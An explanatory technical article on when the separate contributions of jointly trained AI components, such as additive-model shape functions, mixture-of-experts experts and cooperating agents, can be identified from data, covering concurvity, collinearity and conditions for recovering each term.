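# When the Contributions of Jointly Trained AI Components Can Be Told Apart

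## What it means to credit one component

Component attribution assigns an AI system's output, or its success or failure, to the separate parts that produced it. A component is any such part with its own output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses component attribution alongside the related problems of feature attribution, which concerns the effect of the inputs on an output, and data attribution, which concerns the effect of the training data.

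Suppose a system adds the outputs of two components and returns 10. The outputs could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −90 and 100. If the training data contain only the total, all three splits fit perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

### Systems built from parts

An additive model is the plainest system of this kind. It predicts with a sum of functions, each of one input feature:

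f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here β₀ is a constant, and f₁ to f_D are the shape functions. In a neural additive model, each shape function is a small neural network. According to *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026), the attraction is that each feature's contribution is a one-dimensional curve that a person can plot, audit and constrain.

A mixture-of-experts layer, found in many large language models, has a set of interchangeable subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses four for each token. The layer's output is again a sum, which *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes as y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h). Here h is the network's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(h) is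 the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the router's weight for that expert. The sum includes only the chosen experts.

Agent pipelines pass text between components instead of adding numbers. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes two language-model agents, a Thinker that proposes reasoning and a Solver that reads it and produces the final answer.

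Developers often train such parts jointly, adjusting them all at once to improve one overall objective. In the two-number system, suppose the outputs are a and b and the training error is (a + b − 10)². The slope of the error with respect to each output is 2(a + b − 10), so each training step moves a and b by the same amount, and the gap between them never changes. The final split therefore depends on the starting values. If a and b start at 0 and 4, they end at 3 and 7. If both start at 0, both end at 5.

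Real networks do not preserve the gap exactly, because a weight update changes different networks' outputs by different amounts. But the error signal that reaches each term of a sum still depends only on the total. Similarly, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* notes that two agents trained on a shared reward receive the same learning signal even when one contributes little or does harm.

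### Identifiability

Economists worked on this problem long before neural networks. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, illustrate it with a normally distributed quantity whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Observations can determine the difference but not μ₁ and μ₂ themselves, because infinitely many pairs give the same difference. Dufour and Hsiao call two structures observationally equivalent if both imply the same distribution of the observed data, and a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are equivalent.

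Two sets of AI components are observationally equivalent if they give the same combined output on all data of the kind observed. A component's contribution is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling or constants.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) frames identification as whether unlimited data, and so knowledge of the whole population, would determine the parameter. A billion more observations of the total 10 would not distinguish 3 + 7 from 5 + 5. Doing so would require different data, such as a measurement of one component alone, or an extra assumption.

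Identification can also be partial. In Dufour and Hsiao's terms, a feature of the system is identifiable if it is the same in every equivalent structure, so the total of 10 is identifiable although the parts are not. Assumptions can narrow the possible values of the parts. If neither component can be negative, the first lies between 0 and 10, a case that Lewbel calls set identification. If the two must be equal, each is 5, but that split comes from the assumption rather than the data.

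### Functions that sum to zero

In an additive model the same freedom applies to whole functions. Suppose f₁ + f₂ and g₁ + g₂ give the same output on every input that occurs. Write h₁ = g₁ − f₁ and h₂ = g₂ − f₂. Subtracting one model from the other gives

h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) = 0

for every combination of x₁ and x₂ in the support, the region of input combinations that actually occurs in the data. The argument also runs backwards: take any pair of functions that sums to zero on the support, add it to f₁ and f₂, and the result is another perfect decomposition. So to know how ambiguous an additive model is, one has to know which zero-sum functions its support permits. With more than two features the reasoning is the same.

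If every value of x₁ occurs with every value of x₂, h₁ and h₂ can only be constants, one the negative of the other. When x₂ is fixed and x₁ varies, h₂ doesn't change, so h₁ can't change either.

When the support has gaps, more sets of functions can sum to zero across the data. At an invented firm, every employee started work at 22, so experience always equals age minus 22. The functions h₁ = age − 22 and h₂ = −experience therefore sum to zero for every employee. Adding this pair once to a model of pay gives a second model, and adding it twice gives a third. All three models include a constant of 20, and pay is in thousands.

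| Model | Age term | Experience term | Predicted pay, age 42 with 20 years | Predicted pay, age 42 with 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × age | 1 × experience | 61 | 46 |
| B | 1.5 × age − 22 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| C | 2.5 × age − 44 | −1 × experience | 61 | 76 |

The three models predict the same pay for every existing employee. In A experience raises pay, in B it has no effect, and in C it lowers pay by a thousand a year. Their predictions differ only for someone the firm has never employed, such as a 42-year-old with five years of experience. Statisticians use the term concurvity for the general condition in which a function of one feature can replace a sum of functions of the others.

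### Which ambiguities matter

Some of this freedom is harmless. In an additive model, adding a number to one shape function and subtracting it from another shifts each curve up or down, but the curves keep their shapes and the sum is unchanged. This is the first ambiguity listed in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025). Relabelling is also harmless. Swapping expert 12 and expert 90 in a mixture-of-experts layer, along with their router scores, leaves every output the same. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies models that multiply each contribution by further factors. In these models, the harmless changes also include rescaling one factor against another and inserting a factor that always equals one.

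Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on which quantities the user takes from the model. By Lewbel's test, a restriction that picks one version is harmless if it doesn't affect those quantities. In one of his examples, a weighted score passes through an unknown function to give a prediction. Doubling the weights and adjusting the function to compensate leaves every prediction the same, so the scale of the score is usually arbitrary. But when the score is the number of dollars a person would pay for a product, doubling it gives the wrong amount.

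The constant in an additive model needs the same care. In model A, "Ten more years of age add 5 to predicted pay, with experience held fixed" stays true under any shift of the curves, but "Your age contributed 21" depends on where the zero was set. The difference between A and C fails the test under any reading, because the direction of an effect has changed.

### Three senses of "contribution"

So far, "contribution" has meant the term a component adds to the output. People also use the word for the effect of removing the component, and for its share of the credit or blame. These three quantities can differ widely for the same component.

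A component has a written term only if the output is a sum. Additive models and mixture-of-experts layers meet this requirement. The layers of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, meet it in part because each layer adds its output to a running total. Later layers read that total, so what a layer adds can affect the final scores both directly and through the later layers.

Removing a component, or ablating it, captures both its direct effect on the output and its effect through later components. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that setting the output of an attention head, a small part of a transformer layer, to zero removes both its direct addition to the final scores and its effect on every later layer. In a purely additive model, no term feeds into another, so zeroing a term changes the output by exactly that term, and its direct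 contribution equals its total effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct term and the effect of removal for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact. They expected removal to have at least as large an effect as the direct term, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, removal had the smaller effect.

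Removal effects need not be additive. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) gives each component a score, and the scores of the components left in place are meant to add up to the network's output after the others are removed. The paper notes that there is no obvious reason why this should work in a network full of nonlinear interactions. Where it does, the additivity is a finding about the network's behaviour under ablation, since the architecture does not guarantee it.

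Shares of credit have to add up to 100%, because they divide a single success or failure. Removal effects, which measure how much success is lost when one component is taken away, often don't. If either of two agents could solve a task alone, removing one changes nothing, so both removal effects are zero even though the task was solved. If the task needs both agents, removing either one causes failure, so each removal effect is 100% and the two add up to 200%. Dividing credit in these cases requires a rule that can't be derived from the data.

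*AEL* (2026) studies an agent system with a planner, a set of tools and a memory, and computes credit in three ways that roughly match the three senses. The first method scores each module from the record of the run. For the tools, the score is the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. The second replaces a module with its default and measures the change in outcome. The third is the Shapley value, which is a module's marginal contribution averaged over all orders of adding the modules. A combined score weights the three methods 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order. The system's main configuration uses none of these methods and gives each module one third of the credit.

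Such choices affect what the system learns when credit is used as a training signal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes Shapley-based credit for a planner and its workers. These components are roles defined by different prompts to a single shared model.

### True to the model, true about the world

A fitted additive model has an advantage over most AI systems because its written terms are exactly what it computes. If a firm deploys model C, the model does subtract a thousand for every year of experience, and anyone can reproduce its predictions by reading values off the curves and adding them.

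This guarantee doesn't hold for other networks, even when the question concerns one fixed network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and searched it exhaustively for circuits, subsets of the network that do the whole job alone. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its logic. These are toy networks, so we can infer little from the counts about how many to expect in a large model. But the results show that more than one account of a network's parts can match its behaviour perfectly.

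An attribution that describes the model exactly is still limited. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between describing the model and describing the data depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what the bank's model did. On real loan data, attributions that credited only the features the model used were much better guides to lowering the predicted risk of default. For a linear model, these attributions are the terms as written, with each feature measured from its average.

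A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in any one fitted model, since many models may represent the same process equally well. Chen and colleagues simulated a response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and found that attributions that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the true 40. But in a model of mortality, the same approach gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

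In a well-known medical case recounted by Di Cecco, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia data and found in it a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule accurately described the model, but it was an artifact of triage, the way hospitals sort patients for care, and would have been dangerous as medical advice. The model's transparency was still useful because it let doctors see the rule and object.

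Zhang and colleagues criticise papers that present learned shape functions as "how it is in the real world", and support this with a simulation in which the target depended directly on three features. They fitted neural additive models to those three features and to a set that replaced one of them with a feature that largely determines it. The average test error was 0.528 with the right features and 0.539 with the substitute. This gap is about the size of the variation between training runs, so accuracy alone would give an analyst little reason to prefer the right features.

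Retraining the same model may also give a different answer. Kuskova and colleagues fitted a neural model to development data from 1970 to 2023 to learn which variable modulates the effect of resource rents on economic growth. One random seed (the number that sets a network's starting weights) ranked investment first, and another ranked trade openness first. Either result would have looked like a discovery on its own. The remaining hazard is inputs outside the support. The last column of the pay table shows how large it is, with models that have identical records giving 46, 61 or 76 for the same person.

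Disagreement is not inevitable. Di Cecco fitted an additive model to California housing data in several quite different ways, and the fits that converged agreed on the shape functions. This is decent evidence that the shape functions for that data do not depend on the fitting method. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because independent fits can also agree on a wrong answer when the true relationship has a form that the model cannot express, as Kuskova and colleagues warn.

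## Concurvity, or features that can stand in for one another

At the invented firm, age and experience always differed by 22, so the ambiguity was easy to spot. It is usually harder to spot in real datasets, where one feature may match a curved function of another, or a sum of functions of several others. An additive model can then move part of an effect between these features without changing its predictions.

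### From splines to neural networks

Hastie and Tibshirani extended the additive formula in 1986 so that it could predict more than plain quantities. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[Y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here E[Y | x] is the average outcome for inputs x, and g is a link function that the analyst chooses in advance. For house prices, g can leave its argument unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, g is usually the logarithm of the odds. Each shape function then raises or lowers the log-odds, and the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1.

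Early GAMs used smoothing splines, which are curves fitted with a penalty on bending. Analysts fitted them by backfitting. They held all the curves but one fixed, fitted that one to whatever the others left unexplained, and repeated this for each curve in turn until the curves stopped changing. Later versions built each shape function from many small decision trees. The neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains the networks for all the features at once by gradient descent.

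### Functions that cancel

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define concurvity in a way that covers all of these models. Take a set of observed features and a class H of shape functions that the model may use. There is perfect concurvity if H contains functions h₁ to h_D such that, for some constant c₀,

c₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_D(x_D) = 0

for every observation, with the terms not all zero. Constants alone can satisfy this equation, but fitting programs usually rule them out by centring each curve on zero. The solutions that matter are the ones that vary, like the pair that turned pay model A into models B and C. In practice the sum is more often close to zero than exactly zero. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use therefore asks only that a sum of functions of the other features approximate a function of one.

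Collinearity is the special case of concurvity in which the functions are straight lines, so that c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_Dx_D = 0. Analysts often look for collinearity in a table of correlations, which can miss concurvity completely. Suppose X₁ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and X₂ = X₁². Their correlation is exactly zero, because X₁ is symmetric around zero and the covariance is therefore the average of X₁³, in which the positive and negative cubes cancel. Yet h₁(x₁) = x₁² and h₂(x₂) = −x₂ sum to zero for every observation. A linear regression can still separate the effects of these two features, but a GAM can express the same effect as a line in X₂, a parabola in X₁, or any mixture of the two.

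Siems and colleagues tested a similar example. They drew X₁ from a normal distribution centred on zero, set X₂ to the absolute value of X₁, and made the target equal to X₂. The features were again uncorrelated. An ordinary neural additive model nevertheless learned two shape functions whose outputs had a correlation of 0.92, so it was using X₁ as a second copy of X₂.

Features can be collinear without concurvity, but only when H is narrow. For example, if X₁ = X₂ and the model allows only a multiple of x₁² and a multiple of x₂, the two terms cannot cancel unless both are zero. Most GAMs allow a straight line in every feature, so in those models collinearity is a special case of concurvity.

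Siems and colleagues credit the term "concurvity" to Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani's *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (1989), which credits a 1986 report by Buja, Donnell and Stuetzle. The 1989 paper works out in detail how concurvity affects backfitting. With two features, and under mild conditions on the smoother, backfitting still converges, but the update order and starting curves determine which feature's curve includes the part of the effect that either feature could carry. The feature that backfitting updates first absorbs that part at its first update and keeps it. If the other feature's starting curve already contains some of that part, it stays there, and the first feature's curve shifts to compensate.

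If two features are identical and both curves start at zero, backfitting with straight lines assigns the whole effect to whichever feature it updates first. Gradient descent from zero would split the effect evenly, as it did with the two outputs that had to total 10.

### Exact ties and near ties

Suppose X₂ = X₁ and the target is X₁ plus noise. For any number a, the pair

f₁(x₁) = a·x₁ and f₂(x₂) = (1 − a)·x₂

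fits as well as any other. With a = 1 the first feature does everything, with a = 0.5 the two share the effect, and with a = 3 the second feature has a slope of −2 and appears to lower the outcome. More data can't help, because every new observation also has X₂ = X₁. When Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on data of this kind from 40 random starts, the models used both features, although the simulation's formula gave X₂ a coefficient of zero. That zero left no trace in the data.

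Features that are merely close to each other behave differently, and a linear model shows how. Let Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise, where each feature has variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the noise has variance σ². With n observations, the least-squares estimate of b₁ has variance of about

(σ²/n) × 1/(1 − ρ²)

The data carry information about b₁ only through the part of X₁ that X₂ does not predict, which has variance 1 − ρ². The estimate of b₁ becomes less precise as this variance shrinks. Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor.

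| Correlation ρ | Variance of the b₁ estimate, relative to ρ = 0 | Standard error, relative to ρ = 0 | Variance of the estimated sum b₁ + b₂, in units of σ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

As the features become more correlated, the individual coefficients become very unreliable, but their sum becomes slightly more reliable, as the last column shows. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −ρ, so when one coefficient is too high, the other tends to be too low by almost the same amount. The problem is easy to miss because predictions depend mainly on the sum and stay accurate as long as new inputs keep the same correlation.

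More data can separate the effects of highly correlated features, because n is in the denominator of the standard error. With σ = 1 and 100 observations, the standard error is 0.1 for uncorrelated features and 0.71 at ρ = 0.99. Reducing it to 0.1 at that correlation takes about 5,000 observations. At ρ = 1, X₁ has no independent variation, so more data doesn't help.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) found the same pattern with a neural network. They simulated small images with strips of varying brightness and gave the model a second variable that partly determined the brightness of some strips. The more strongly the brightness depended on this variable, the more images their method needed before its estimate of the image's own effect approached the true effect. When the second variable could be fully read from the image,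 the estimate did not converge.

### Why flexible shape functions make it worse

Concurvity depends on the class H as well as on the data. Each function that a designer adds to H might cancel against others, and using neural networks adds a great many functions.

This happens in NeuralProphet, a forecasting program that Siems and colleagues tested, in a model simple enough to check by hand. The model can represent a time series as a daily cycle plus a weekly cycle, each a sum of sine and cosine waves. By default the weekly cycle has three wave frequencies, the fastest of which repeats every 2⅓ days. That is slower than anything in the daily cycle, so the two components have no wave in common. Siems and colleagues raised the number of frequencies to 400 in each. The seventh weekly wave repeats once a day, just as the first daily wave does, and every seventh weekly wave after it also matches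 a daily wave. The larger model fitted the data better, but its two components were full of fast oscillations that cancelled each other.

Clusters in the data can also cause concurvity. Buja and colleagues describe two features that are always either both negative or both non-negative. A function that steps up at zero in one feature then cancels a function that steps down at zero in the other. A straight line can't make that step, but Buja and colleagues observed that flexible smoothers tend to approximate it.

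Smoothing splines are partly protected against concurvity because fitting them penalizes curvature, which leaves only straight lines unpenalized. Buja and colleagues show that for this reason a model built from cubic smoothing splines has exactly tied solutions only when the features are exactly collinear. In the X₂ = X₁² example, the penalty would favour the line in X₂ over the parabola in X₁. This preference comes from the penalty, though, and it becomes weak when the sample is large and the penalty is small.

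According to the same 1989 paper, an additive model is meaningless on a finite sample unless its curves are restricted. If everyone in a dataset has a different income, an unrestricted function of income can assign each person any value, so it can reproduce any function of age. The curves in neural additive models are less restricted than splines. The original design includes optional units that produce jagged curves. According to Zhang and colleagues, these can fit even coin-flip noise, although later work found that ordinary units perform better in practice.

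Pfeuffer and colleagues apply this reasoning to deep networks. Their motivating example is a model that predicts alcohol misuse from a brain scan. Sex is correlated with misuse for social reasons and is also visible in the scan, so a network given only the scan will assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain. The obvious fix is an additive model with one term, f_X, for the scan and another, f_Z, for known covariates such as sex.

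Now suppose there are n training scans, and the last layer of the network computes q features for each, with q larger than n. Take any linear function g_Z of the covariates. To reproduce its values on the training scans, the last layer has to satisfy n linear equations with q adjustable weights. Provided the scans' feature vectors are linearly independent, a solution g_X always exists. Then for any number λ,

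(f_X − λg_X) + (f_Z + λg_Z)

gives the same fitted values as f_X + f_Z. The training loss can settle while the two terms remain arbitrary. No relation between scans and covariates in the wider population is necessary. The concurvity arises because the network can interpolate, that is, pass exactly through any set of values on a sample of this size.

More data can fix this form of concurvity. Since g_X and g_Z match only on the training scans, they diverge on new ones, and a large λ will harm accuracy there. In simulations with a network of about 21,000 parameters, ordinary joint training approached the true image effect as the sample grew, but was well short of it with fewer images. Smaller networks generally needed less data, although the results were erratic. The simulations by Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that both terms can be estimated with enough data, unless the image encodes the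 covariate completely. Their appendix draws a stronger conclusion, that one cannot simply estimate both terms when one of them is a deep network.

An ordinary neural additive model is also less able to interpolate than an image network, because each subnetwork receives a single number. A function of age in whole years must give all 40-year-olds the same value, so it can't reproduce a function of income whose value differs among them.

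### Seven variables, two explanations

The simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which one feature replaced another at little cost in accuracy uses a dataset that Kovács designed in 2022. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The other variables follow from them:

X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise

X₅ = X₃² + noise

X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise

X₇ = X₁X₂ + noise

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

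The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in Y. Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the formula for Y. But X₅ nearly equals X₃², so X₅³ nearly equals X₃⁶, and a curve in X₃ can replace a curve in X₅.

| Features given to the model | Test error (root mean square), average over five seeds | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
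| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

No model can score below 0.5, the noise in Y. According to the formulas, a model fitted perfectly on unlimited data would score 0.500 with X₅ and about 0.5025 with X₃, because X₃ lacks only the slight noise in X₅. This small advantage for X₅ is about a quarter of the variation between training runs, and most of the gap in the table must come from imperfect fitting.

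A reader would draw different conclusions from the two models' plots. The first model has a curve for X₅ and nothing for X₃, and the second has the reverse. Neither is absurd, because the simulation generates X₅ from X₃, and raising X₃ would therefore raise Y. But someone who could change X₅ directly would see no sign in the second model that doing so was worthwhile.

Siems and colleagues gave all seven features to a neural additive model and ranked them by importance, measured by the average distance of each feature's shape function from its mean. In the best-fitting of 20 ordinary runs, X₄ scored 0.066 and X₂ scored 0.053. Both ranked above X₅, which scored 0.043, even though the formula for Y includes X₅ but not X₂ or X₄. X₆ is built from X₂ and X₄, and the model had evidently used them as partial substitutes for it. When they added a penalty on correlated shape functions, X₁, X₆ and X₅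 took the top three places.

### How far fitted models disagree on real data

An early example of the problem comes from a dataset of 330 ozone measurements. Buja and colleagues modelled ozone from three weather variables, two of which described a temperature inversion, the layer of warm air that traps pollution near the ground. The curve for the inversion's height changed when they added its temperature to the model. They suggested that height might have been standing in for temperature.

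Donnell, Buja and Stuetzle (1994), in *Analysis of Additive Dependencies and Concurvities Using Smallest Additive Principal Components*, later tested the ozone data for concurvity directly. Their method looks for functions of the features whose sum is as close to zero as possible, and it doesn't need the target. They found that concurvity was present and might affect how people interpret the additive fits.

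*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of fitting algorithms. It compares a range of GAMs trained on ten classification datasets. The most accurate ones had similar accuracy but qualitatively different shape functions. One dataset was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended. Of three models with similar accuracy, two showed an effect of race and one showed none. For length of stay, one model's curve was flat, while another's showed risk rising steeply.

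Two versions of the explainable boosting machine help show the cause. Both build their shape functions by adding small trees one at a time. The standard version takes the features in rotation, fitting each to the remaining error. The "best-first" version always picks the feature that reduces the error most, so a feature contributes little or nothing if stronger ones already carry its information. On COMPAS, their prediction losses were 0.586 and 0.589, but the standard version showed clear effects of race and gender, while the best-first version showed almost none.

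Chang and colleagues also deleted race from the standard model, which raised its loss by only 0.1%. A model that uses race openly therefore fits the data only slightly better than one that recovers most of the same information through other features. A flat curve for race is no evidence that the data are free of racial bias, which may be the most important practical consequence of concurvity for an auditor.

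The substitution worked less well for some groups than for others. For the 31 Asian defendants, the best-first version's loss was 6.5% higher than the standard version's. That group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but census data showed a similar pattern, with the loss 19% higher for the 271 people in the "Other" race category, compared with 5% higher overall.

Some disagreements in the comparison have causes other than concurvity. In a set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors tend not to take this measurement in healthier patients, so the true risk drops sharply at exactly 332. The tree-based model captured the drop, but the spline model couldn't bend quickly enough and distorted the curve from 300 to 600. The spline model would have this problem even with one feature, because splines are limited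 in the shapes they can fit.

Retraining one algorithm with different random seeds removes this complication. Siems and colleagues did this 60 times with neural additive models on the California housing data, with a test error of around 0.58. The importance of individual features varied across seeds, and the terms for households and population largely cancelled each other out. A penalty on correlated shape functions reduced the variation, most clearly for strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. The penalty barely changed the importance of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features.

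These results seem at first to conflict with those of Di Cecco, who found that different fitting methods produced similar shape functions for the same housing data. Even the staircase curves from boosted trees followed the same profiles as the smooth neural ones. The discrepancy may be partly because Di Cecco compared the curves themselves, whereas Siems and colleagues reported the spread of a summary score.

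The size of the networks probably matters more. Siems and colleagues gave each feature a network with five hidden layers of 72 units. Di Cecco's neural additive model gave each feature two hidden layers of eight units (64 per layer across all eight features). Networks that small have far fewer ways to produce functions that cancel each other out. If so, the stability of an additive model's curves on correlated data depends heavily on a setting that most people choose for accuracy alone. Varying only the network size on the housing data would test this explanation.

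## When contributions can be recovered from data

If every value of each feature can occur with every value of the others, the data determine each feature's contribution, meaning its term in an additive model, up to a constant. The support is then a product region, which is a rectangle for two features and a box for three.

### Changing one input at a time

The proof compares two inputs that differ in only one feature. For a model with two features, f(x₁, x₂) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂),

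f(a, c) − f(b, c) = f₁(a) − f₁(b)

because β₀ and f₂(c) cancel. The left side contains only combined outputs, which the data determine. Each comparison gives the difference in height between two points on the first curve, and together the comparisons give its whole shape. Only its overall height stays free. The same steps with the features swapped give f₂.

With more features, the analyst holds all but one fixed. *Identification and Estimation in Panel Data Models with Nonparametric Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2026) uses this step in a proof about panel data (repeated observations of the same people or firms) and notes that the step relies on product support.

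A product region also makes it possible to test whether an additive model is right in the first place. In an additive model the difference between a and b is the same at every c, so

f(a, c) − f(b, c) − f(a, d) + f(b, d) = 0

for the four corners of any rectangle. Di Cecco proves the converse for any number of features: on a product region, a function that passes this test everywhere is additive.

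Suppose the data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁². The comparison needs two observations with the same x₂ but different x₁, and on this curve those are always a pair with x₁ = a and x₁ = −a. The data therefore determine f₁(a) − f₁(−a), which measures how asymmetric f₁ is around zero, but any symmetric part of f₁ could belong to x₂ instead. At the invented firm, where experience was always age minus 22, no two employees differ in age alone, so the first step of the proof is impossible.

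The proof also works without a full rectangle of data. Suppose the firm's employees had started work at any age from 20 to 24. Those with 18 years of experience would be between 38 and 42, and those with 22 years would be between 42 and 46. Comparing the oldest and youngest people with 18 years of experience gives f₁(42) − f₁(38), the same comparison at 22 years gives f₁(46) − f₁(42), and adding the two gives f₁(46) − f₁(38). An analyst can combine short comparisons this way across any connected region, but each one adds estimation error, so a narrow band requires much more data. Clusters that share no value of either feature cause concurvity because no series of comparisons connects them.

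### How much dependence is too much

Correlated features can still fill a product region, which only requires every combination of their values to be possible. Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes (2026), in *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs*, assume that the joint density of the inputs stays between two positive bounds, an assumption they call restrictive. The terms of the sum are then unique if each must average zero. Under these bounds, their estimator recovers all the terms with a total squared error of the same order as its prediction error, although accurate prediction of a sum does not by itself guarantee accurate terms.

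Let hⱼ be the difference between two models' curves for feature j. If the inputs were uniform and independent, the cross terms would average out, and the mean squared difference between the models' predictions would be at least the sum of the variances of the hⱼ. Under the real distribution, this lower bound shrinks by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the highest density to the lowest. If that ratio is four, the mean squared differences between the centred curves add up to at most four times the mean squared difference between the predictions.

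Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove uniqueness under weaker conditions. With two features, their conditions amount to a maximal correlation below 1. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation c that any function of one feature can have with any function of the other. For centred functions h₁ and h₂,

average of (h₁ + h₂)² ≥ (1 − c) × (average of h₁² + average of h₂²)

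so the two can't cancel unless c is 1. On the curve x₂ = x₁² the ordinary correlation can be zero while c is 1. The inequality also covers near misses. At c = 0.99, the curves' total squared error can be up to 100 times the squared error of the predictions. Il Idrissi and colleagues' result extends to interaction terms, but *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes computing such a decomposition from dependent inputs as a difficult and open problem.

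Interactions can distort even the additive part of a fit when the inputs are correlated. Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026) present *MOSAIC*, a method for finding hidden factors in scientific time series, and prove that with independent inputs the best additive fit recovers each input's own average effect exactly, even if the inputs interact. Take y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the best additive fit is x₁ + x₂. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the best additive fit adds a parabola of about 0.5x² to each input's curve, so the plots show a bend that comes entirely from the interaction.

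Even when the terms are unique, simple averages don't reveal them. If y = x₂ and x₁ and x₂ have the same correlation of 0.9, the average of y at a given x₁ is 0.9x₁, although x₁'s own term is zero. Di Cecco trained a separate network on each housing feature and then combined the networks with fitted weights. The test error was 0.499, compared with about 0.39 for jointly trained additive models, because each network had also learned the effects of correlated features. Joint training lets components compensate for one another, but they need it or a similar procedure to avoid counting shared effects twice.

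### Terms multiplied by gates

Kuskova and colleagues extend the positive result to a model in which one variable can change another's effect. It predicts a time series from recent values of several source series:

prediction = β + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) × Πₖ gⱼₖ(xₖ)

Each source j has its own function fⱼ, which the model multiplies by positive gates. A gate above 1 amplifies the source's effect, and a gate below 1 damps it. For example, if temperature strengthens the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, temperature is a modulator and should have a gate that varies. The source's contribution, in the sense of its written term, is the product of fⱼ and its gates.

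Doubling fⱼ and halving one of its gates leaves the product unchanged. Kuskova and colleagues remove this scale ambiguity by requiring every gate to average 1. Taking logarithms turns a product of gates into a sum, so changing one input at a time works again. This determines each gate up to a constant factor, which the averaging rule fixes.

Their theorem gives conditions under which unlimited data would determine each source's product, its modulators and the shape of every gate. The terms of different sources must be unable to cancel one another. Each source and its modulators must together fill a connected product region. All functions must be continuous, and a source's function can't be zero over a whole interval, because a gate that multiplies zero has no detectable effect. The analyst must choose the candidate modulators before fitting, and the model may list only those that have an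 effect.

These conditions can fail even when the inputs are independent. If temperature can modulate two sources, adding a function of temperature alone to one source's term and subtracting it from the other's leaves the sum unchanged. Kuskova and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting as modulation only the part of a term that depends jointly on the source and the modulator. Their approach requires further assumptions, including that no source also modulates another source's term.

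The theorem fails completely when modulators are collinear. Suppose x and z are always equal, and their gates are proportional to eᵃˣ and eᵇᶻ. The product of the gates is proportional to e⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ˣ, so the pairs (a, b) = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit equally well. Yet z appears to amplify the effect with (0, 1) and damp it with (3, −2). Requiring the gates to average 1 doesn't help, because the source's function absorbs any constant. The number of variables in an interaction can also become ambiguous. If x₃ always equals x₁, the three-way product x₁x₂x₃ equals the two-way function x₁²x₂.

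### Effective rank

Kuskova and colleagues propose a check that needs only the inputs. Compute the covariance matrix of the candidate modulators' recent values, find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ (the variances along its principal directions), and calculate

effective rank = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

The result is m if the data spread equally in every direction, and 1 if they lie along a single line. Two standardized variables with a correlation of 0.9 have the covariance matrix

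| | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.9 |
| z | 0.9 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is 2² / (3.61 + 0.01), or about 1.10. It would be 2 with no correlation and 1.01 with a correlation of 0.99.

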